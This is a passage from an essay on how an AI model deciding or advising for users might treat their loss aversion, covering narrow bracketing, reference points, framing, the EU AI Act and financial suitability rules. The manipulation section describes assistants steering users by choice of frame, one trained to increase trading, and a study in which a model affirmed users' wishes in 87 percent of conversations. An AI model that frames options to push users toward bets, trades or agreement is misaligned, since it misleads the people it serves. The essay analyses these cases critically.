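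A and D together give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.50, which is 10 pence better either way. Yet 28 percent of participants chose A and D for real money, and about 60 percent did when the stakes were hypothetical and a hundred times larger. When the researchers displayed the combined results, nobody in the laboratory chose A and D, and 6 percent did in a survey of the American public. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that about 89 percent of people in the survey bracketed narrowly. Education and mathematical skill made no significant difference.

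They also proved that almost any narrow bracketer can fall into this trap. The exceptions are people whose caution about a gamble stays the same when every payoff rises or falls by the same amount. The simpler user isn't one of them, because their caution depends on whether they could lose.

Suppose this user must either take the $150/$100 flip or pay $15 to avoid it. They must also choose between a sure $120 and a bet that pays $250 if the same coin lands heads. If they judge each choice separately, they pay the $15, because they value paying at −33.75 and the flip at −37.5. They also take the bet, because they value it at 125 and the sure money at 120. They end up with $235 or −$15. The flip and the sure $120 would have given them $270 or $20, which is $35 more however the coin lands, so an assistant that predicted and copied both of their choices perfectly would cost them $35.

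Grouping some of the risks doesn't fully solve the problem. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the result to people who consider some sources of income together and others separately. They can still make dominated choices, with the same kind of exception, although grouping more sources together makes such choices easier to avoid. An assistant that managed a user's savings and insurance in separate modules could make the same mistake.

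Choosing A and D shows that a person isn't considering the choices together, but other choices in that experiment reveal much less. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed tests that could also rule out narrow bracketing. Across experiments on investing, dividing money between people and shopping, 40 to 43 percent of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing and at most 16 percent with broad bracketing (considering all the choices together). After adjusting for how easily each model fits any behaviour, narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, only 5 percent fell in between. Ellis and Freeman took this as a sign that narrow bracketing may be a rule of thumb and not a preference.

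Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, found the same habit where there was no risk. They paid online workers to decode sequences of letters. Some workers chose between 15 sequences for a total of $6 and 30 sequences for a larger total. Others had to do 15 sequences and chose whether to do 15 more for extra pay, which led to the same totals. In one version, the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional work, while the second wanted only $2.07. Combining the choices only required adding 15 to 15 and $2 to the payment, so the second group can't have been avoiding a difficult calculation.

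This is better evidence of a mistake than the reflection experiments provide for any other attitude to risk. Almost no one chooses A and D when the totals are on the page, and no plausible set of values favours being 10 pence worse off. Seeing the totals may leave people's loss aversion as strong as before.

### How often investors look

Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler argued in 1995 that the same habit, applied over time, explains why investors demand such high returns for holding shares. In Rabin's summary, investors with ordinary loss aversion would demand these returns if they judged gains and losses year by year, even when they were investing for much longer.

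As a rough example, suppose shares beat a safe account by an average of 7 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points and independent, normally distributed returns. If the simpler user compares the two once a year, $100 in shares has a value of about +0.8, so they would only just choose shares. If they compare every month, the same $100 has a value of about −1.9 each month, so they would choose the safe account.

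Experiments support the idea. Ellis and Freeman describe a 1997 study by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters in which people invested less in a risky asset when they chose and saw results one period at a time than when they chose for three periods at once. The three-flip result above has the same pattern.

But judging risks separately over time isn't always a mistake. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that people may react to each gain or loss as news about what they can afford later. Someone who suffers when each monthly statement arrives has a reason to care about monthly losses, even if they know that gains will probably offset them. This doesn't justify choosing A and D, because both gambles were settled at the same time. An assistant also has less reason to be cautious on these grounds if the user has asked for infrequent reports.

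### Applying the user's own λ to the total

An assistant can correct narrow bracketing without deciding whether loss aversion is an error. It keeps the user's λ of 2.25 but applies it to the combined result of the risks the user faces. It then accepts a series of a hundred flips, worth +2,487 to the user when judged together, instead of refusing each flip because it is worth −37.5 when judged alone.

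Other risks in the user's life matter too. Suppose their finances at the end of the year will be above or below what they expect, with a standard deviation of $5,000. Adding a single coin flip then raises the value of the year's total by about 40, even with λ at 2.25. The flip hardly changes the spread of results, and its average gain of $25 counts more than double in the half of cases where the user is behind. An assistant that took account of all the user's risks would therefore accept nearly every favourable small bet, just as it would if it removed λ.

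Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that something similar happens to Buchak's theory: if rational people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time, REU recommends almost the same choices as expected utility theory. Thoma sees this as a problem for REU because it is meant to be a real alternative. For an assistant, it is partly good news, because the dispute then matters little for small, frequent risks. It still matters for decisions the user may face only once, such as having an operation or buying a house.

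The case for accepting today's flip as part of a series depends on someone accepting the later flips too. A person who expects to refuse the other 99 is deciding about a single flip. An assistant with authority over all 100 can accept them all, so it has a better reason than its user had to judge them as a series.

The assistant should still ask first. It can ask whether the user would like it to accept about a hundred such bets over the next year, with an average total gain of $2,500 and a 1.8 percent chance of an overall loss, rather than asking about one flip. Rabin and Weizsäcker's results suggest that many people will change their minds when they see the total. If the user still says no, the assistant has learned that narrow bracketing was probably not their reason, which it could not have learned from any number of separate refusals.

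### The user's total or the developer's

The developer of an assistant can add up choices across many users. If a million users each take one independent flip, the total gain averages $25 million with a standard deviation of only $125,000. A developer who looked at that total would see no reason to let the assistant refuse the flip.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the choice between these viewpoints the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent acts as a proxy for humans, but it may be unclear whether it represents the individual user or whoever controls many such agents, such as a designer or regulator.

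In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first. If a designer must set one policy for a hundred independent cases, however, always choosing the first accident looks indefensible from the designer's position. That policy saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

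Her other example is a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a crash that kills two. Some drivers would stay in their lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying kills 300 people on average and changing kills 200.

Thoma observes that such systems are usually designed to maximise the expected value of a specified goal, which implicitly takes the designer's side. She doesn't think the choice between the two sides is easy. Proxies for users would need adjustable risk settings and would almost certainly produce worse overall results. Making the systems proxies for designers would impose one attitude to risk where people reasonably disagree, and leave users to live with choices they would not have made. Sharing responsibility doesn't remove the conflict, because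 it seems unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases, or designers for the overall result of following each user's caution.

Coordination can sometimes give each user a reason to accept the designer's policy. For example, every driver may be safer if all cars follow the same rules. But Thoma's examples have no such benefit. There, the designer's policy doesn't change the odds in any individual case, and it takes the gamble that a cautious user would refuse.

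The designer's view is more persuasive in Thoma's examples than for the coin flip. A rescue centre or a car puts other people at risk, and someone who doesn't know whether they will ever be a victim has a better chance of survival under the policy that saves more lives. With the coin flip, the user's own money is at stake, and other users' wins don't help a user who loses. Thoma also notes that people who face a certain kind of risk very often may have reason to be neutral about it for their own sake. That is the strongest case for an assistant to average over small bets, and it depends only on the user's own total.

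### When risks do not average out

The 1.8 percent figure depends on the flips being independent. If every pair of flips has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of a hundred flips rises from $1,250 to about $4,130, and the chance of an overall loss rises to about 27 percent. Adding more flips barely helps, since the chance never falls below about 26 percent. The simpler user would still accept the hundred correlated flips, valuing them at about +1,640. But if all hundred results depend on one toss, the user is making a single bet to win $15,000 or lose $10,000, which they value at −3,750.

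A developer has particular reason to worry about this, because copies of one assistant share the same errors. If the assistant believes a coin is fair when it lands heads only 38 percent of the time, each flip loses $5 on average, and more flips make an overall loss more likely. The copies can also affect one another. Thoma's piece for the LSE, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), points out that a designer can ask which driving styles are safest when self-driving cars interact, while an individual has to take the other cars' behaviour as given. Similarly, a share may be a good purchase for one user but a bad one if a million assistants buy it in the same minute.

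A series of favorable bets can also ruin someone. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a bet that returns three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. With a fair coin, someone who stakes everything ten times in a row ends up with about 58 times their starting money on average, but has a 99.9 percent chance of being left with nothing. The $100 coin flips are less dangerous because the stake stays the same, but a user with only $500 and no credit still has about a one in five chance of running out of money before the hundred flips are over.

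Samuelson also assumes that his colleague can't stop partway, but users can normally take back control. If users quit as soon as they are $300 or more behind, about 35 percent will stop early with a loss, and the average gain will fall from $2,500 to about $1,700. The series remains favourable because each flip still adds $25 on average. But an assistant that quoted the 1.8 percent chance of loss for the full series would badly misinform such a user. If the user has stopped early in the past, the assistant should quote 35 percent instead.

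Samuelson suggests that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which would divide the risk instead of adding to it. A hundred flips that each win $1.50 or lose $1 have the same average gain as the original flip, $25, but a standard deviation of $12.50 instead of $125, and they can't lose more than $100 in total. When an assistant can split a stake among independent risks, it can often give a cautious user most of the gain without overriding their caution.

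A developer could do the same for a million users by pooling their flips and paying each user an equal share of very nearly $25. Without pooling, about half would lose $100 and the other half would keep their winnings.

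## Who sets the reference point when an assistant describes the options?

An assistant can't apply a user's λ to one bet or a hundred until it knows which outcomes count as losses. That depends on the reference point, which measuring λ does not reveal. So an assistant that has decided to defer to its user's loss aversion may still not know whether to take the coin flip.

Suppose the simpler user from earlier, whose λ is 2.25, has $2,000 in the bank. The assistant can describe the flip as an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The user then counts from $2,000, values the flip at −37.5 and refuses. The assistant can instead say that the user's balance will be $2,000 if they decline, and either $2,150 or $1,900 if they accept. If the user counts from zero, all three balances are gains. The flip is then worth 2,025, compared with 2,000 for declining, so they accept.

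A user who is saving for something that costs $2,150 may instead see every lower balance as a shortfall. Declining is then a certain loss of $150, worth −337.5, while the flip offers an even chance of no loss or a loss of $250, worth about −281, so this user also accepts. The simpler user refuses only when the reference point is within $60 of their present $2,000. An assistant that knew λ exactly and promised to respect it could still get either answer by shifting the reference point a little.

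### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, where Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A, the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option.

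The word "saved" encourages people to use everyone dying as the reference point, while "die" encourages them to use everyone living. Loss aversion alone can't explain why preferences switch, because each version contains only gains or only losses. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the switch mainly to the curvature of the value function. Saving 600 people seems less than three times as good as saving 200, and 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400. An assistant that removed the loss-aversion parameter, λ, from its model of the user would therefore leave this framing effect in place.

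The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples with 6,271 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. That corresponds to a gap of roughly 29 percentage points instead of 50. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, put a version about Covid restrictions to 1,000 Americans in 2020 and found a gap of about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the other pandemic replications that Gaines reviews did find the effect.

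Kahneman and Tversky had already found the same reversal with money, in a pair of questions that Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) quote in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Most people who imagined receiving $1,000 preferred a certain gain of $500 more to an even chance of gaining $1,000 more. Most people who imagined receiving $2,000 preferred an even chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. In both questions, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. But those choices were hypothetical, and most of Harrison and Swarthout's subjects, who chose for real money, ignored a description of this kind.

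### Which reference point deserves respect?

The usual assumption is that people measure gains and losses from what they have now. An assistant that respected this would refuse the coin flip. But "now" can be ambiguous. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bettor who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet that would win back the $140. With the 1992 exponent and λ, and no probability weighting, a bettor who counts from their present position needs about an 18 percent chance of winning to accept. One who counts from the start of the day needs only 5.9 percent, which is below the 6.7 percent at which the bet breaks even on average. An assistant that deferred to the second bettor would help them chase their losses.

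The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people count from what they recently expected. Someone who expected a gamble compares each result they might get with each result they might have got. Here is how the simpler user would value the feelings of gain and loss from the coin flip:

| | Takes the flip | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to refuse | −37.5 | 0 |
| Expected to take it | −78 | −119 |

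A user does better by doing what they expected to do, whether that is taking the flip or refusing it. (Kőszegi and Rabin also count the money itself, which adds 25 to the first column but doesn't change either result.) Suppose the assistant mentions at breakfast that it has a coin flip planned for the evening. If the user gets used to the idea, taking the flip may be the better choice by evening, even though the user would have been better off expecting no flip and taking none. An assistant that respects expectations therefore has to consider how they were formed.

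Goals can also serve as reference points, as for the user saving for a $2,150 purchase. Someone who needs only $1,900 for this month's bills would also accept the flip, because either result would cover them. Respecting a goal makes sense if reaching it matters to the user, but Tversky and Kahneman note that people's aspirations may be unrealistic. A user who would have to double their savings by Friday to meet a goal may benefit more from changing the goal than from an assistant that encourages more risk.

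A default, meaning what happens if the user does nothing, has the weakest claim to be the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman recount that credit-card companies wanted shops to call the difference between card and cash prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. Calling it a discount made the card price seem normal, and people mind a surcharge more than they mind missing a discount. The "normal" retirement age in Reck and Seibold's study seems to work similarly. If an assistant places bets unless the user objects, refusing a bet means giving something up, and respecting the user's reluctance to do so would mostly mean respecting the designer's choice of settings.

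### When describing becomes manipulating

A description can change how people feel about a result as well as what they choose. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that someone who thinks about their overall wealth may be less upset by an occasional loss. They conclude that in such cases "the adoption of a decision frame is an ethically significant act".

Framing is harder to police than falsely gloomy forecasts, because every statement can be true. The assistant has to frame the flip in some way, but it can do so without choosing each description to steer the person toward a particular answer.

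If a user asks to see only their total balance because daily losses upset them, the assistant helps by describing their account that way, just as people use framing on themselves for self-control. If a brokerage's assistant did the same without being asked, because it led to more trades and commission, that would be manipulation. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the user would object if they learned what the other description was and why the assistant avoided it.

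A well-meaning assistant might believe that loss aversion is an error and describe every favourable bet in terms of final balances so that the user will accept it. This is paternalism about means, but it is less open than accepting the bet against the user's wishes, because the user thinks the decision was their own. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people are normally unaware of other ways to frame a decision. A user's agreement under one description is therefore weak evidence that they would agree under another.

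### Remedies

An assistant could show the user both descriptions. Gaines tested this with a third group, who read about deaths and lives saved together. This group chose the certain option significantly more often than either of the other groups, though its choices should have fallen between theirs if the two descriptions cancelled out. The sample showed little framing effect to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how well showing both descriptions reduces that effect. But it suggests that the combined description has effects of its own.

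Stating final outcomes works very well when one option is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman first ran the paired choices that Rabin and Weizsäcker later repeated, 73 percent of students picked the worse combination, but nobody did in a group that saw the combined results. In the coin flip, the better choice depends on how the coin lands, so final balances can't expose a mistake of that kind. They may just lead the user to judge the outcomes from a lower reference point. If the user then accepts, the assistant can't tell whether they have seen past an illusion or lost sight of what they could lose.

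The assistant could instead ask for the user's own reference point, such as the balance they would be unhappy to fall below this month. That number should be easier to state than a whole attitude to risk. The question can still suggest an answer, particularly if it mentions the present balance.

Or the user could set the reference point in advance, by telling the assistant to describe every bet as a change from a balance they chose in January. The assistant could then no longer pick the description that suited it for each offer. A fixed reference point would also keep the simpler user's choices consistent with expected utility theory. It would need updating if the user lost their job or inherited a house, and the user should decide when to change it.

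The case for these last two remedies rests more on argument than on experiments. Asking for a benchmark makes the reference point the user's own, while fixing it limits what the assistant can do with it. An assistant could do both for small bets. For a large, rare decision, it could show the user both descriptions and point out any difference in the answers they lead to.

### Language models as choosers and advisers

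The wording can also sway the assistant. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models problems like the disease problem and told them to answer directly. When the wording mentioned losses, the models chose the safe option less often, by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). The gap usually shrank when a model could first read a few short notes about each option, perhaps partly because most of the notes favoured the safe option. For GPT-4o-mini, though, the gap was 60 points with no notes and 66 with four.

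Models that reason before answering may be less affected by whether options are described as gains or losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The wording had little effect on the reasoning models, but it affected conversational models more than it affected people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

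That advantage seems to shrink when the model gives advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and stated the chance of success in some versions and the matching chance of failure in others. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. The wording changed the answer in 32 percent of cases overall, and in about a third for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been among the steady reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study. A plausible explanation is that a model can calculate the average outcome of a gamble over money, while most of these scenarios don't include enough information for a calculation to settle the answer.

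Models rarely switched directly between "yes" and "no" (0.6 percent). Most often, a model that was uncertain when it read about success said no when it read about failure. In the disease problem, loss wording instead made people bolder, but the certain option also sounded like a loss there, whereas here only the proposed action did. A worried user who asks about a 40 percent chance of failing may therefore get more discouraging advice than one who asks about a 60 percent chance of success.

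Zhang and colleagues also tested two remedies on three of the models. Stating both probabilities cut the share of changed answers from 34 percent to 7 percent, which is about how often a model gave different answers to identical questions. Telling the model to look past the wording cut the share only to 23 percent. So an assistant can guard fairly well against the effect of wording by restating the user's question with both probabilities before it answers. This makes its advice more consistent, though the advice could still be bad.

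A prompt can change a model's attitude to risk more easily than it can change the model's sensitivity to wording. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave ten models Holt and Laury's ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. They told the models to act as a highly cautious person or as someone who loves risk. Eight of the models chose very differently in the two roles. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded, and DeepSeek-chat took more risk when told to be cautious. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar pattern on a risk-tolerance questionnaire, where models were close to neutral unless a prompt shifted them.

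These prompts describe extreme characters, and most users fall between them. Every prize in the Holt and Laury lotteries is a gain, so the experiment doesn't show where a cautious model would place the line between gains and losses. A developer who tells an assistant to "be cautious" hasn't specified a reference point.

An assistant may also change a description without anyone intending it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise interviews and product reviews. Most changed the framing of the original in about 15 percent of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. These models are now old, but current assistants also summarise offers before users see them.

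It is less clear whether an assistant's advice changes what people do with real money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked about 420 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 gave the charity an average of £25.8, compared with £28.3 after talking to another person and £30.4 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, although people rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. There is only weak evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice.

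The AI seems to have adapted to its users. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the £97 prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. It also affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations. The result offers little reassurance about an assistant that chooses descriptions for their effect, because nobody had told this one to persuade anyone, and the decision involved neither risk nor a choice of frame. Maier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

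### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

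Framing can produce decisions that people would not otherwise have made, but the other conditions are harder to meet. A true description of a bet is not deceptive in the ordinary sense, and a company could argue that users who know every payoff and probability can make an informed decision. The disease problem is evidence against that argument, since students' choices depended on the wording even though they had all the numbers.

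A developer might train an assistant to increase trading, and the assistant might learn by itself which descriptions lead which users to trade more. According to the Act's recitals, a company need not intend the harm, but it is less clear whether the Act's word "purposefully" covers a technique that nobody chose.

The ban in Article 5 would most plausibly apply to an assistant that tried different frames on an indebted user until one persuaded them to stake their savings. An assistant would probably not breach it by using final balances to describe the coin flip (win $150 or lose $100) to a thousand users who could afford to lose $100, even if all of them would otherwise have refused the bet. Each user could lose at most $100, and the group would gain $25,000 on average.

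## What must a financial adviser do when a client fears losses or wants to sell in a panic?

Regulated financial advisers must find out how their clients feel about losses and consider this in their recommendations. These duties go well beyond avoiding the kind of manipulation that the AI Act bans. They also bind firms that advise through software, so they are an obvious source of rules that an AI assistant could follow.

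Suppose a client put $40,000 into a share fund five years ago. The investment grew to $60,000, then fell to $45,000 over the last three months, and the client calls to sell all of it. The adviser has to decide whether to argue and, if the client still wants to sell, whether to carry out the order.

### Willing to lose and able to lose

FINRA supervises American brokers. Its rule *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile, which includes age, finances, other investments, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The broker must also have reason to think the customer can afford the commitment. Since June 2020, recommendations to ordinary investors have instead fallen under Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the SEC, the federal securities regulator. This regulation uses the same profile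 but requires the recommendation to be in the customer's best interest and makes the broker consider costs.

FINRA's guidance describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness to lose" some or all of an investment in exchange for a chance of higher returns. This combines willingness with risk capacity, which is how large a loss a person can bear financially and may be more or less than the loss they are willing to risk.

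European law separates a client's risk tolerance from their ability to bear losses. Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires an adviser to find out both and recommend only what fits both. The EU securities regulator's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (ESMA, 2023) treat ability to bear losses as part of the client's financial situation and risk tolerance as part of their objectives.

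The United Kingdom kept both tests after leaving the EU. In July 2023 its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They aren't responsible for a loss from a risk inherent in the product if they reasonably believed the customer understood and accepted that risk.

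If a recommendation has to fit both tolerance and capacity, the lower of the two sets the limit. Suppose two clients have $60,000 each. The first needs $45,000 for a house next year, so they can afford to lose only 25 percent, though they are willing to lose 40 percent. The second won't need the money for twenty years but would not accept a loss of more than 10 percent. If the adviser assumes that shares could lose half their value, the first client should have at most half their money in shares and the second at most a fifth.

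The rules therefore protect clients who want to take too much risk, but they don't let an adviser override a client's caution. FINRA notes that people with a long time horizon can usually take more risk, but some don't want to. Even an adviser who is convinced that the cautious client is merely loss averse can't recommend putting half the money in shares unless the client's answers change.

An adviser can, and sometimes must, question the client's answers about risk. For example, if a client has a cautious risk profile but ambitious investment goals, ESMA expects the firm to contact them and resolve the contradiction. It also wants clients to understand that safe assets pay little. But a firm must not encourage a client to change their profile just to make a product look suitable. ESMA suggests checking for profiles that changed shortly before a recommended purchase.

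If no product meets a client's wish for green investments, ESMA lets the client relax that wish for a single recommendation. The firm can't make a similar exception for risk tolerance.

### How advisers find out

ESMA tells firms not to rely on clients' descriptions of themselves. A firm should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. It can also show figures or graphs of a falling portfolio and ask how the client would react. These questions are better than asking people to call themselves "moderate" or "aggressive", but clients are still predicting their own reactions, and the experiments on loss and regret give some reason to doubt such predictions.

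American brokers have more freedom to rely on what clients tell them. According to FINRA, they can generally do so unless the questions were confusing, the client shows clear signs of diminished mental capacity, or something else suggests that the information is wrong. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the duty of care advises that firms should generally not make a recommendation until they have all the essential information.

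The two systems also differ on narrow bracketing. FINRA lets a broker judge a recommendation by its effect on the customer's whole portfolio, but only if the customer agrees. A customer can insist that each investment match their risk tolerance, which could exclude a risky holding that would have offset their other risks. ESMA expects a firm that manages or advises on a whole portfolio to assess it as a whole and make sure it is diversified.

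When two clients invest together and can't agree on their objectives, ESMA tells the firm to use the more conservative ones or decline to advise. It thinks averaging the clients' knowledge and experience would probably break the rules. Using the more conservative objectives is a reasonable way to protect the more cautious client, but it lowers the bolder client's expected returns.

### If the client insists on selling

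The client with the $45,000 fund is asking to sell rather than to buy something risky, but the adviser's duty is much the same. ESMA requires every recommendation to be suitable, including a recommendation to hold or not to sell. Under Regulation Best Interest, "stay invested" is also a recommendation. An adviser who tells every frightened client to hold, without checking whether one of them needs the money next month, could break either set of rules.

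The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, explains that a broker who has agreed to monitor an account implicitly recommends holding whenever a review leads to no change, even if the broker says nothing. Without such an agreement, the broker has no duty to monitor the account, and so no duty to call the client when the market falls.

If the client still wants to sell, the broker can carry out the order. The SEC says Regulation Best Interest does not require a broker to refuse an order that goes against the broker's recommendation. But the SEC lists accepting such an order among the practices that can involve a conflict of interest, since the broker may earn a commission.

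European advisers must not recommend an unsuitable trade, but clients may place orders on their own initiative. The firm then checks only whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the product, and warns them if not. It can often skip this check for simple products such as ordinary shares. The FCA also has guidance on "insistent clients", who want to go ahead against their adviser's recommendation. The adviser should explain why they advised against the transaction and what its risks are, then get the client's acknowledgement, preferably in the client's own words.

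In all three places, then, clients make the final decision about their own money, and the adviser's duty is to give good advice before they decide. American investment advisers, who have a continuing relationship with their clients, owe a broader fiduciary duty. The SEC describes this as a duty to adopt the client's "goals, objectives, or ends". When a client wants both to retire comfortably and never to see a loss, that phrase doesn't help, because the adviser must first decide whether avoiding losses is one of the client's ends.

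### What happens to people who sell in a panic

In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2022) studied 653,455 accounts held by 298,556 households at an American brokerage between 2003 and 2015. They counted a panic sale when the value of a household's shares fell by at least 90 percent within a month and at least half of that fall came from trading. For example, a household whose shares fell from $60,000 to $6,000 in a month would count if at least $27,000 of the drop came from selling.

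About 9 percent of households made a panic sale at least once. At any given time, only about 0.1 percent of investors were panic selling, though the rate rose to as much as three times that level in severe market falls. Panic sales were more frequent among men, people over 45, married people, people with more dependents, and investors who rated their own experience or knowledge as excellent. The last finding supports ESMA's distrust of self-assessment.

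Panic selling harmed the median investor in normal conditions but protected people from further losses in a long decline. The adviser can't know which way the market will go after our client sells. If the client sells their holding for $45,000 and buys back when it costs $54,000, they get only 83 percent of their shares back. If the price falls to $36,000 before they buy, they get 25 percent more shares than they sold.

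Staying out of the market can cost a client more than selling at a bad moment. About 31 percent of the panic sellers did not return to risky assets during the study. Of those who did, nearly 59 percent were back within six months. An adviser who has failed to prevent a sale can therefore still help by agreeing with the client on when to review the decision.

The definition identifies panic from people's actions alone, so some of these households may have sold to buy a house or pay for a divorce. It also misses anyone who sold half their shares out of fear. And the study measured only money, so it can't show whether a client who slept better after selling was worse off overall.

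A client who wants to sell in a panic may have discovered that they can't live with losses they once thought they could bear, in which case they need a safer portfolio permanently. Or they may feel differently in a month. People tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, as Ross and Lo note in their study of AI advice, so neither the client's old questionnaire nor their call to sell is an unbiased measure of it.

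### Adapting to a bias or moderating it

Michael Pompian and John Longo proposed a rule for such cases in 2005, which Pompian's textbooks for wealth managers repeat. An adviser can moderate a bias, meaning that they try to talk the client round to the portfolio that standard theory recommends. Or the adviser can adapt to it and build a portfolio that the client will be comfortable with. The choice depends on the client's wealth and on whether the bias comes from faulty reasoning or from emotion:

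| | Faulty reasoning | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthier client | Some of each | Adapt |
| Less wealthy client | Moderate | Some of each |

Loss aversion counts as emotional in this scheme, so an adviser would adapt to it when the client is rich and compromise when the client is poorer.

Wealth matters because fear of losses does far less harm to a rich client, who can cover their spending even with a poor portfolio. Someone with $5 million who spends $60,000 a year can keep everything in cash. Someone with $300,000 who withdraws $20,000 a year will run out in 15 years if the money only keeps pace with inflation, but in about 23 years if it earns a steady 4 percent above inflation.

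That is a good reason to talk to the second client for longer, but it only shows what the client gives up by being cautious, not that the caution is a mistake. It is also hard to reconcile with the suitability rules, because the client whom the adviser should push hardest towards shares is often the one least able to bear a loss. The 4 percent is an average, and a crash in the first few years of withdrawals could leave this client worse off than cash would.

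Pompian and Longo distinguish reasoning from emotion because information can correct a miscalculation but rarely removes a fear. This distinction is a plausible guide to what an adviser can achieve, but not to which attitudes deserve respect, since a client might gladly lose a fear that no argument can remove. Many cases also involve both reasoning and emotion. A client who wants to sell after every bad monthly statement may be loss averse and also judging each month in isolation, which is called narrow bracketing. An adviser who treated the whole reaction as emotional would never show the client the combined results.

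The rule is based more on professional experience and case studies than on comparisons of how clients fared under it. But there is a good argument for adapting that doesn't depend on the table. Suppose a client has $100,000 and the share market falls by 40 percent before recovering completely. With 80 percent in shares, the portfolio falls to $68,000, and a client who sells then and stays in cash misses the recovery. With 50 percent in shares, it falls to $80,000, and a client who can tolerate that loss gets back to $100,000. Even an adviser who considers loss aversion simply an error should therefore recommend the safer portfolio if the client would sell the riskier one after a fall.

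### Human advisers and language models

These rules assume that advice depends mainly on the client. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, tested that assumption with data on Canadian households and their advisers. Client characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the share of clients' portfolios held in risky assets. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to about 30 percent. Advisers' portfolios strongly predicted those of their clients, so the investments of many clients seem to have reflected their adviser's attitude to risk rather than their own.

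Language models seem to have the opposite problem. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, stated risk tolerance and other characteristics varied almost independently. They asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to the answers to find which characteristics best predicted the recommendations.

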